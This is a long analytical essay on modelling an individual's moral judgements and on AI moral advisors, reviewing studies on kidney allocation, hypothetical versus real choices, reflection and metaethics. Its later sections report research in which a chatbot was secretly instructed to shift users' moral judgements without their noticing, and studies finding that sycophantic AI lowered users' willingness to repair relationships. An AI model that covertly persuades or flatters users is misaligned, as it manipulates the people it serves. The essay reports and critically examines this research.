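Even an accurate weight doesn't show why a feature matters to someone. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 American participants, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys and explained their choices aloud. Some counted a patient's past drinking or smoking against them because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after a new kidney. Others did so because they held patients responsible for ignoring warnings. A model would give drinking a negative weight for both groups, but the groups would probably disagree about a patient who drank heavily for years and has reliably stopped.

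Participants also had different reasons for caring about time on the waiting list. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought about how long the patient had suffered, and some thought it was only fair to serve people in order. A model given only the number of years can't distinguish between these reasons.

Some participants filled in facts that the descriptions left out. One favoured a patient with a dependent because ten more years of life could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. The description gave the number of dependents but not their ages. Four participants said they needed more information to decide, and that it might change their answer. If someone imagines a toddler in one session and a teenager in the next, their choices may change even though their values haven't.

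While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but when comparing two patients began to treat those hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. It's unclear how much weight a model of this person should give to working hours. A model fitted to choices made before the interview might give them no weight, while one fitted to later choices might give them substantial weight.

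Other strategies don't correspond to a fixed set of weights. One participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if those numbers were close, so dependents decided the outcome in some pairs but had no effect in the rest.

When the interviewers showed participants five possible strategies, many said that adding up weighted features best matched their own. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights. Some also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. So people's explanations can reveal things that their choices don't, but the explanations aren't a perfect record of how people decide. Asking for reasons may also have caused some of the changes of opinion.

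Keswani and colleagues directly compared people's own accounts with fitted models. They asked participants who had completed all five sessions to score how strongly each of the eight patient features had influenced them, to rank the features, and, if they wished, to describe their strategy in words. They compared these answers with Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.

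The gap between the scores and the fitted importances was largest for the participants who gave the most consistent answers. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on very few features but still reported that several others mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it was not significant with the rankings or the written descriptions in place of the scores.

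The scoring scale may have produced part of this gap. Participants gave each feature a score from −3 to 3, and Keswani and colleagues ignored the sign and converted the scores into shares of the total. Suppose someone decides almost entirely by years of life gained but cares slightly about the other seven features. They give years of life gained a 3 and the others a 1 each. Its share is then 3/10, or 30%, even if it accounts for 90% of the model's predictions. That is the largest share anyone could report for one feature without saying that some other feature didn't matter at all.

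A better test would be to predict people's held-out choices from the importance they say they give each feature, then from the fitted weights, and compare the accuracy. If the fitted weights did much better, that would suggest people don't know what drives their choices. But a feature that someone cares about may rarely decide the kinds of choices in the study, so a low fitted importance doesn't show that the person is mistaken.

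### Same verdict, different grounds

Two judges can agree on nearly every verdict and still give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short items from the ETHICS dataset, most of them about everyday situations. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of the items.

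For some items, the people and the models also chose the grounds for their verdicts from a list of ten, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of grounds both chose by the number either chose. If one judge chooses harm and respect and the other chooses only harm, the overlap is 0.5.

| Average overlap in grounds | Ordinary acts | Excuses for not doing a duty |
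|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Between people and language models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Among the three leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

In one item, someone says they needn't pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. The verdict from every person and every model was to reject the excuse. But two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model's stated reason was that it was morally wrong. An equally irrelevant but innocent excuse might produce different verdicts from those two people and the models.

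For a personal model, the small overlap between people's stated grounds matters more than the gap between people and models, which Machidon and colleagues emphasise. Many people evidently reached the same verdict for different reasons. The study had only five annotators, with similar Central European backgrounds, so the exact figures could differ elsewhere. The grounds that people and models state may also not be what led them to their verdicts.

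Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar pattern in the case of a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives. Wu and Dreher had five language models do the same.

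In the smaller group, people rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale if the physician reported the fraud. All five models also gave higher ratings for reporting it. But people didn't see a physician who reported it as keener to help others (a change of −0.01), while the models' ratings of this motive rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility towards the colleague in a physician who reported the fraud (+0.66), while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

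Hostility was also less closely linked to the rating of the physician's character in four of the five models than among people. These are only correlations, but they suggest that if a new version of the case said the physician had reported the fraud to ruin a rival, people would probably lower their ratings by more than most of the models would. Two people who agree about the original case could also differ on the new one, so a personal model needs cases that state the motive as well as cases that leave it open.

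### What people do when the choice is real

If a moral preference is what someone would do when the choice has real consequences, the obvious test is to compare hypothetical answers with real choices. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer would receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 would stop it. Any money left at the end could be multiplied by up to ten. Participants had met the other volunteer and believed they were watching the shocks live, but the videos were recordings.

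Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They would have kept £1.53 on average, while the people making the real choice kept £12.52. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% of them expected people to inflict less harm when the choice was real.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the short description asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. People making the real choice could compromise by paying, say, 50p in each round, which would leave them with £10. The average and spread of the answers to the short description are almost exactly what we would expect if two people had kept all £20 and the other 24 had kept nothing.

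Three more detailed versions narrowed the gap. In the most realistic one, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, but had to imagine the money and the shocks to the volunteer. They chose to keep about as much money as the people making the real choice. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, much of the original gap seems to have come from how the short description presented the choice, rather than from the choice being hypothetical. This is encouraging for researchers who want to predict conduct, because writing more detailed cases is much easier than arranging real ones.

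But the groups were made up of different people, so the experiment can't show whether a person's answer predicts what they do. If everyone kept exactly £11 more than they said they would, the averages would differ greatly, but a model could predict exactly what each person kept by adding £11 to their answer. The averages could also match even if the people who promised the most gave the least.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared answers and conduct in the same people. Participants first judged hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas. Later, they faced one cage holding five mice and another holding a single mouse, and could either let the five receive an electric shock or direct it to the one. No mouse was shocked, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choice. A separate group, who considered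 the mouse dilemma only hypothetically, were about twice as likely to say they would spare the single mouse as the first group were to spare it.

Several psychologists questioned how much the experiment shows. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that the real dilemma involved shocking mice instead of killing people, and that other researchers had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems. Someone who refuses to sacrifice a person might not mind giving a mouse a brief shock, so a mismatch between the two answers needn't mean the person failed to act on a principle.

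In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defend the size of the study. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a link between the dilemmas and the real choice as weak as the equivalent of a correlation of about 0.15. Among people who faced the hypothetical mouse dilemma, the same link was about 0.21, and the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link that strong in the real choice.

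These figures support the finding but make it less surprising. A correlation of 0.21 means that people's trolley answers barely predicted even their hypothetical answers about mice. If we used the trolley answers to guess whether someone was more or less willing than average to shock the single mouse, we would be right about 57% of the time. So the result may be due less to a gap between what people say and what they do than to how poorly their answers to one kind of case predict their answers to another. A more direct test would ask people what they would do with the mice and, some weeks later, give them the real choice.

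Inconsistent answers also weaken any link between words and deeds. If a set of hypothetical answers has a reliability of 0.7 and a single real choice has a reliability of 0.4, the highest correlation we could expect to observe is:

√(0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53

Even a perfect link would therefore look moderate, but still much stronger than the weakest link this study could reliably detect.

Real choices don't reveal people's principles either. Someone may shock the single mouse for the sake of the other five, or because they would find it harder to watch five animals suffer. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of classifying every decision to act in such dilemmas as utilitarian and every refusal as deontological, because this assumes a theory of how people decide without testing it.

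The hypothetical answers didn't predict the real choice, but *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports that they did predict some of what participants thought and felt about it. This may be the more useful result for everyday verdicts. Mia may condemn lying about being busy, do it anyway when she is tired, and feel bad afterwards. Her verdict was misleading if "preference" means what she does, but her discomfort suggests that it sincerely expressed what she values.

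None of these experiments tested verdicts on everyday acts. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* cites research that came closer, in which the usual pattern of trolley answers also appeared when the harm was losing a job or income. But that pattern concerns groups, and the answers were still hypothetical. To test a personal model, researchers could ask people to judge cases about promises and punctuality, then record whether they returned a borrowed book or turned up for an appointment on time. They would need to observe each person many times, because anybody can miss one appointment.

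### What people would endorse on reflection

Mia might say that neither her quick verdicts nor her lapses show what she values. She might prefer us to look at what she would accept after thinking carefully. Philosophers have made this idea more precise in two main ways.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly, with enough information and no personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that would account for these judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they can revise either one, and they continue until their principles and judgements fit together. In the more demanding version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The result is always provisional, since a new case or argument can upset it.

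Suppose Mia believes three things:

1. It's wrong to tell a friend that her dull wedding speech is wonderful.
2. It's fine to tell a gap-toothed grandchild that their smile is the most beautiful in the world.
3. If two lies both serve only to spare someone's feelings, they are equally acceptable.

She can't keep both verdicts and the principle if both lies serve only that purpose. She might decide that the lie about the speech is fine after all, or that the one to the grandchild is wrong. Or she might give up the principle, perhaps because the friend still has time to improve the speech. We can see the conflict in her earlier ratings, but we can't tell from them how she will resolve it.

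The other approach is to ask what someone would want under better conditions. In a 1977 article on morality and rational behaviour, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of the person would want their actual self to want. A fully informed Mia would already know whether the speech could be rewritten, so she would have no reason to ask, but she might still want the real Mia to ask before passing judgement.

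Correcting factual mistakes is the easiest part of this to model. In the earlier example, Ella judged Sam's lie about the speech harshly because she thought the friend still had time to rewrite it. If she learned it was too late, her verdict would fall from 3.8 to 1.4 without any change in her weights. A model given her weights and the corrected facts could predict the new verdict.

It's much harder to predict how someone's weights would change, and nobody can check the prediction against the verdicts of an ideally informed Mia. A model that predicts her actual verdicts more accurately can even be worse at predicting her reflective views. Suppose she has given 100 verdicts and would withdraw ten of them on reflection. A perfect model of her reflective views would match only 90 of her verdicts, so it would score lower than a model that matched all 100 but was wrong about her reflective views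 ten times. Asking people which of their conflicting answers they stand by would help a little, but it tests brief rather than ideal reflection.

A deeper objection is that reflection may have no single end point. Mia could resolve her three beliefs in at least three ways, and her choice might depend on which case she thinks about first, or whom she talks to. In the kidney interviews, questions about their reasons prompted some people to change their minds, so different questions might have led them to different views. The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem for full information in 1994. We may need to live through some experiences to appreciate them, but each one can change how we see the next, so their order could affect what a fully informed person wanted. Tersman (2021) adds in *Moral Disagreement* that philosophers describe the reflective method rather vaguely, so it can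 be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it properly.

One reply is that we can count a view as settled if every reasonable path of reflection would lead to it. Mia might change her mind about white lies to friends depending on which arguments she hears, but condemn cheating a business partner whichever arguments she hears. Her reflective preference would then be definite about cheating and indefinite about white lies, and a model could report it that way. Another reply is that the path is part of what makes the conclusion hers, so two equally careful paths could each lead to a view that Mia can rightly call her own. I think the first reply is more useful for a machine, because it gives a way to decide when the model should not give a definite answer.

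Some psychologists doubt that people have definite preferences even before they begin to reflect. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often work out their preferences when someone asks for them, and that the method of asking affects the answer. In a well-known example, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If they were reporting a stored preference, choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order.

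Moral choices may have the same problem. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests testing whether people answer differently when they choose between two patients than when they fill in a missing feature to make two patients equal. Suppose Mia says that two extra dependents would balance five fewer years on the waiting list. She should then find it hard to choose between two patients who differ only in those ways. If she reliably picks the one with more dependents, the two methods imply different weights, and it's unclear which set reflects what she values.

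Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. People in the kidney studies nearly always repeated their choices on easy pairs, which would be surprising if they made up their values each time. They may have stable general values but have to work out what those values imply when they conflict. If judging many cases helps people decide what matters to them, asking questions partly creates the preference that the model learns, but the person can still endorse it.

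### Does a verdict state a belief or express an attitude?

So far, "preference" has covered verdicts like "that was wrong" as if they were like preferring tea to coffee. Philosophers disagree about whether they are. According to *cognitivism*, a moral verdict states a belief, which can be true or false. Moral realists add that its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. On their view, if Ann says that Poe wronged Avery and Ben denies it, one of them must be mistaken, just as if they disagreed about the age of the Earth.

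A moral realist would say that a personal model of Ann learns her beliefs about right and wrong, some of which may be false, so it is misleading to call this "learning her preference". On this view, if most careful judges disagreed with Ann, she would have some reason to think she was mistaken. A crowd model could therefore inform her even when it predicted her own verdicts badly.

*Non-cognitivists* hold that a verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a desire. Tersman explains that they can understand a moral disagreement as a clash between desires that can't all be satisfied. "Learning a preference" is a natural description on this view. Ann's attitude can't be false, although it can depend on a false belief, for instance about whether Avery needed the money. If Ben feels differently, that doesn't in itself suggest that Ann is wrong about anything.

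Some positions fall in between. Simple subjectivism holds that when Ann calls the loan wrong, she is reporting that she disapproves of it. She could then use a good enough model of her attitudes to check whether her moral statements were true. The usual objection is that Ann and Ben would both be right about themselves, so they wouldn't really disagree. Some relativists say instead that Ann's verdict is true if it follows from her moral standards. She could then use a model of those standards to find mistakes in her verdicts, such as when she condemns Poe for something her own principles excuse.

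Predictive accuracy can't settle this dispute, because Ann could give the same ratings whether she was stating beliefs or expressing attitudes. Tersman also discusses whether moral disagreements would survive if everyone were fully informed, unbiased and careful, and that question does matter for personal models. If Ann and Ben would then agree, ideal models of their reflective views would be identical, and only their present verdicts would need separate models. If they would still disagree, incomplete reflection wouldn't fully explain their differences.

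The evidence on this is limited. Tersman describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett that linked some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to insults. John Doris and other philosophers tentatively conclude that this difference from the North might well persist under ideal conditions, because ignorance of the facts doesn't seem to explain it. Critics reply that we don't know whether the difference would survive systematic reflection.

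Whether verdicts are beliefs or attitudes also affects what a rating measures. Over and Greenberg's slider has "Unsure, Lean Fine" as one of its lower labels and "Extremely Unethical" as its top one, so the lower part seems to measure confidence and the upper part severity. If verdicts are beliefs, these are clearly separate quantities. Ann might be certain that the late loan is slightly wrong, while Ben only suspects that it is very wrong. If verdicts are attitudes, strength of disapproval can represent severity, but it's less obvious what confidence would be. It could be how easily new information would change the attitude. Either way, researchers would learn more by asking separately how wrong an act is and how sure the person feels.

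## Should a machine advise or act on one person's moral views?

A model of one person's moral judgement may be good enough to make predictions but not good enough to give advice or to act. Suppose Mia lends her friend Joe £300, and he promises to repay it within 30 days but misses the deadline. A personal model could predict how harshly Mia will judge Joe. An app built on that model could also advise her whether to ask for the money, or send Joe a demand on her behalf. A wrong prediction would do Mia almost no harm, but a demand she would never have sent could lose her a friend, and Joe would suffer too.

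### Three proposals

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. The advisor they propose would take the user's declared values, such as animal welfare or fair trade, gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those values. Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about what they consider appropriate in different situations, and the software would infer rules from their answers. They could also choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by a Catholic expert. Giubilini and Savulescu didn't build the advisor. The nearest working example they give is a phone app that finds restaurants serving vegan,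 vegetarian or humanely raised food.

The idea adapts a 1952 theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth, which explained moral statements by how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, is consistent, and has no personal interests or passions that could distort the reaction. Firth's observer would have one answer for everybody, whereas the advisor's answers about what a person ought to do would be conditional on that person's principles.

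Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, object that people's values change and that people often can't say what their values are. The team, which again included Savulescu, proposes a language model called iSAGE, trained further on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and records of behaviour. When the user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe the kind of person who made the user's past choices, which values such a person puts first, and what they would probably do now. It would also give its reasons and say how confident it was.

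Their example is Alex, who cares about her family but has a new job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that she is visiting home less often and suggest video calls. Giubilini and colleagues describe their contribution as theoretical, and nobody had tested a language model for this purpose when they wrote. The earlier prediction studies suggest that the user's comments on particular cases would be more useful to iSAGE than a general interview.

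In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) go further and propose software that would act for its user when dealing with other automated systems. It might decide whether to lower the thermostat to save energy, or whether to switch off an ad blocker on an independent newspaper's website. The software could make only those moral choices that the law leaves open, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics.

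The input comes from a questionnaire about everyday situations. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down, and the user decides whether to stay and help the clerk. The user then scores four possible reasons for the choice from 1 to 5: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms and personal experience. The system's designers have already scored each action on the same four reasons. The system compares the two sets of scores like this:

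similarity = Σ min(uᵢ, dᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, dᵢ)

Here u is the user's score for a reason and d is the designers'. In the paper's worked example, a user takes a ripe fruit from a private park whose gate is open, and scores the reasons 1, 5, 1 and 5. The designers' scores are 1, 4, 1 and 3, so the similarity is 9/12, or 0.75. This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the system stores the choice as one of the user's dispositions. In a new situation, the system could find the most similar stored situation and choose the action that most resembles what the user did there.

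This check could throw away useful answers. Elsewhere in the paper, someone who would help the clerk gives the scores 5, 2, 2 and 5, while the designers' scores are 5, 2, 4 and 1. The similarity is 10/16, or about 0.63, so with the same threshold the system would learn nothing from a clear choice. This might happen often, because people often reach the same verdict for different reasons. Donati and colleagues allow for a looser threshold, or for designers' scores tailored to the individual. They present a formal model without data, and they leave open what the software should do when no stored situation matches, with possibilities including doing nothing and choosing at random.

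More general advisors are starting to appear. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), for example, describes one that combines several language models, but building a working program doesn't show that its advice helps anyone.

### Why use the person's own views?

If careful, well-informed people can disagree about whether Mia should press Joe for the money, an advisor that gives everyone the same answer will disagree with some of them, but one that applies Mia's own values can help her without first deciding who is right.

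It might also make her more consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people lack the time to collect the facts, let bias distort how they apply their principles, and often fail to act on their conclusions. Software could remind Mia that she readily excused another friend's late repayment last year. But the software may have missed a difference between the two cases, for example that the other friend had just lost her job. Asking Mia about the difference would therefore be better than assuming that one of her reactions was a mistake.

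The argument from self-knowledge is that software could notice patterns in our behaviour that we miss, as other people sometimes do. Giubilini and colleagues cite evidence that people remember their own past choices in a flattering way, which a written record could correct. In their example, iSAGE concludes from Alex's behaviour that family has become less important to her than her career. That conclusion goes too far, because she may care as much as ever but have a demanding boss. The record can show that she visits her family less often, but only Alex can say whether her values have changed.

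### Errors, changes of mind and lost practice

One objection is that an accurate model also copies Mia's mistakes. If she judges men who pay late more harshly than women who do the same, the model's advice may make her prejudice look like a moral principle.

Giubilini and Savulescu's best reply is that advice based on principles can contradict the user's intuitions and make her reconsider them. Someone who declares herself a utilitarian might learn that she ought to give away most of her income. She might then give more than before, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. This reply works less well for a model fitted to verdicts than for an advisor that starts from declared principles, because the model is designed to agree with the verdicts. It could flag a verdict that doesn't fit Mia's usual pattern, but not a prejudice that runs through all her verdicts. An advisor would need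 arguments and information from outside the model to detect such a prejudice.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that users would reconsider their views. They cite research showing that people tend to accept advice that suits their existing views and reject the rest, which would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An advisor that learned from these reactions would become more agreeable. People can choose agreeable human advisors too. Liu and colleagues give Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has already partly chosen the advice. Software has one advantage, because its designers can decide not to train it on whether users liked its advice.

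A model could also hold Mia to views she would otherwise have outgrown. Liu and colleagues argue that people's values depend so much on experience and context that there is no moment when someone could enter their "true" values. iSAGE is partly a response to this problem, because it would keep learning from new data. But if Mia follows its advice, her behaviour no longer shows what she would have done without it.

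Suppose that, without advice, Mia would press a late-paying friend for the money half of the time. The model always advises her to press. She follows the advice without thinking 60% of the time and otherwise decides as before. She now presses her friends 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. The model therefore appears to be 80% accurate, although it would have been only 50% accurate if she had not seen its advice. Giubilini and colleagues mention the risk of such self-fulfilling prophecies. One remedy is to ask for Mia's verdict before showing her any advice, and to update the model only with those verdicts.

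People who rely on an advisor may also get less practice at making moral decisions. *Rage against the authority machines* argues against deferring to machines on moral questions, partly because people who defer fail to do their part in the moral community. It favours iSAGE and "Socratic" advisors, which question users instead of giving them answers. A Socratic advisor might ask Mia whether Joe has explained the delay, and whether she would want a reminder in his position. This would take more of her time, so she might prefer an advisor that just gives her an answer.

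### Does personal advice assume relativism?

The advisor can tell Mia to ask for the money and tell someone with different values to let it go without implying that whatever each person believes is right for that person. A dietitian can plan meals for a vegetarian without believing that eating meat is wrong. Similarly, Mia's principles can require her to be frank with Joe even if those principles are mistaken. Giubilini and Savulescu reject ethical relativism, and hope that people who see the consequences of their own principles will come to hold better ones.

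A practical problem remains, because the advisor would work just as well for people with terrible principles. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose "moral filters", basic limits set by a panel of experts, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They argue that setting these limits doesn't require a theory of moral truth, since liberal societies already enforce some rules on people who reject them, so that everyone can live together.

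Liu and colleagues reply that any choice of filters favours some moral principles over others. A filter against racial discrimination, for instance, could block advice for a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. For everyday cases, the larger problem may be that such basic filters would rarely apply. Filters against killing and stealing, for example, would not catch Mia humiliating Joe in front of their friends. Stricter filters would catch more unkindness but would also override more of the reasonable disagreements that personal advice is supposed to respect.

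### Effects on other people

Joe never agreed to let a model of Mia's views decide how she treats him. One reply is that people have always acted on their own moral views, and others have had to live with the results. Mia could write an angry message without any software. Donati and colleagues add that the law and built-in constraints would limit what a personal profile could do. They compare giving users this power to a free press, which is valuable whatever people print.

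The comparison supports Mia's right to hold and express her views more strongly than it supports letting software act on them automatically. If she called Joe herself, she might hear that he was upset and soften, but software that sends a demand on day 31 removes that opportunity.

It also matters whose time or money the software gives up. In one of Donati and colleagues' examples, an assistant swaps its user's place in a queue with that of a person in a wheelchair. If the user is ahead, only the user waits longer, since everyone else keeps their place. If the assistant instead let the other person in ahead of the user, everybody behind them would wait longer because of a moral view they may not share. An assistant could therefore have more freedom to give up its user's time or money than other people's.

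Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sharing an advisor with a partner or close friends, so that it considers the partner's or friends' values when a choice affects them. It could remind someone that their partner is vegetarian before they book a restaurant. This gives some of the people affected a say, but they have to share information about their values, and the advisor still doesn't account for the values of strangers.

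Joe might have a personal assistant too. Suppose Mia's model treats a deadline as a promise, while Joe's treats it as a rough intention between friends. This conflict would exist without the models, and they could help by revealing it early. The two assistants might agree on three monthly payments of £100. But they couldn't find a fair compromise just by averaging the two people's ratings, because Mia and Joe may use the scale differently, and neither model contains information about whose view should count for more. If the assistants can't find terms that both people accept, Mia and Joe will have to talk to each other.

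### Do chatbots change people's moral views?

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot's moral outlook affects its users. They gave GPT-4o either rule-based (deontological) or outcome-based (utilitarian) principles. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about causing harm. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more on their own. Causing harm led to a better overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas, which let Lyu and colleagues estimate separately how much each person avoided harmful acts and how much they cared about outcomes.

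The two groups started out alike, then each moved towards the principles of the chatbot it had talked to. The table shows the gaps between the groups' averages, in standard deviations.

| | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-based inclination | 0.98 | 0.73 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.53 means a random member of the rule-based group would score higher on rule-based inclination than a random member of the other group about 65% of the time. With no gap, the figure would be 50%. This is a substantial effect for a single session, but it may not show a change of outlook. The final test used the same dilemmas people had discussed with the chatbot, so they might have remembered some of their conclusions about those cases.

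A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbots also affected people's views on policy. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which in turn reduced their support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The chatbot had not discussed any of these policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. These estimates assume that the change in inclination caused the change in policy views, and randomly assigning people to chatbots doesn't guarantee that.

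In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. It did not extend to judgements about punishment. The control chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The title's claim about "values" is broader than the evidence, which consists of scenario ratings.

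It's unclear whether a person would have been less persuasive than a language model. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), for instance, found substantial changes in verdicts on trolley problems but had no comparison group that received the counterarguments from a human.

These chatbots promoted an outlook that the researchers had chosen. A personal advisor that started from Mia's own values would probably push her less towards someone else's. But the same experiments suggest that it could strengthen whatever values it attributed to her, including any it had inferred wrongly.

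### Assistants that side with the user

An advisor can also do harm by agreeing with its user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied its effects on people dealing with conflicts in their own relationships. Participants who received sycophantic responses were less willing to repair the relationship than those who received less flattering ones, by 28% when they read responses in a hypothetical chat and by 10% when they chatted live. One possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis, is that the sycophantic model was less likely to encourage users to consider the other person's perspective.

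Sycophantic AI may also affect users' relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI changed how participants approached the people close to them. The paper's explanation is that friends and relatives seem demanding compared with software that gives effortless understanding.

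A personal model isn't necessarily sycophantic. If Mia condemns people who shame their friends, an accurate model would also condemn her when she does it. But the model relies on Mia's account, which may leave out that she told Joe there was no hurry. Language models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas are also highly sensitive to whose point of view a story takes. An advisor could judge the story twice, once as Mia tells it and once as Joe might, and tell her if the verdicts differ. That would reduce the effect of her wording, but it couldn't supply the facts she left out.

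### Would people accept it?

In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2022) asked a representative sample of 446 people in the UK how acceptable it would be for AI to measure various traits, including moral traits such as bravery and sexism.

| Traits | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 49% | 23% |
| Moral | 40% | 26% |
| Other personality traits | 34% | 30% |

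One of the paper's captions gives 44% instead of 40% for moral traits. With either figure, more people opposed the idea than supported it, and about a third took neither side. People who expected the scores to be more accurate found them more acceptable.

Better accuracy may not be enough to win people over, because many believe their own morals are unusual. Purcell and Bonnefon sorted people into 16 profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. In one study of 495 Americans, 88% underestimated how common their own profile was. Paying people for accurate guesses didn't eliminate this underestimation in a second study. Random guessing would also produce some underestimation, since most people have common profiles, and it is hard to overestimate how common those are. In another study, participants generally expected AI to do worse with unusual people.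 Those who expected this most strongly also tended to think AI would do worse with themselves.

People may be partly right, although Purcell and Bonnefon treat this as a bias. Two people who share one of the 16 profiles can still disagree about many everyday cases, and models that draw on other people's answers work less well for people with unusual weights.

The survey is only a rough guide to whether people would want a personal advisor. It dates from before chatbots became widely used, and Purcell and Bonnefon were interested in scores that other people could see, for example on a CV or a dating profile. Someone might use a private model of their own views but object if an employer asked to see it.

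### Different limits for prediction, advice and action

If the app only predicts that Mia would rate Joe's lateness 4 out of 5, she can ignore a wrong prediction. Preferably, the app should show her the prediction only after she has given her own rating. The main protection she needs is privacy, because the prediction could embarrass her if Joe saw it.

To advise Mia, the app needs more than a forecast of her verdict, because whether she should ask for the money depends on facts that aren't in her past verdicts, such as whether Joe has been ill or has forgotten. The app should ask about these, say which of her values its advice relies on, and give the strongest reason for doing something else. It should also remind her that it has only her side of the story. If Mia is unsure what she thinks, the app should help her compare the options instead of picking one for her.

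Before sending Joe a message, the app has to decide whether to check with Mia. Suppose that p is the probability that she would approve of the message, c is the cost of sending one she wouldn't approve of, and a is the cost of interrupting her to ask. If asking her would prevent the mistake, the app should act on its own only when:

(1 − p) × c < a

The personal models of everyday dilemmas described earlier were right about 63% of the time. At that accuracy, the app should act without asking only if a mistake would be less than about 2.7 times as bad as an interruption (1 / 0.37). At 95% accuracy, the limit would rise to 20 times. Sending a friend an unwanted demand is surely more than 20 times as bad as asking Mia a question on her phone, so even a model that accurate should ask first.

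When weighing the harm of a mistake, the app must also count the harm to Joe, and Mia can't decide alone how much that harm matters. Her approval doesn't make every message fair to him, so the limits on harassment or humiliation should apply even when p is 100%. If the app writes to Joe, he should be able to tell that software sent the message and easily reach Mia herself. In most cases the app could just draft the message and let Mia decide whether to send it.
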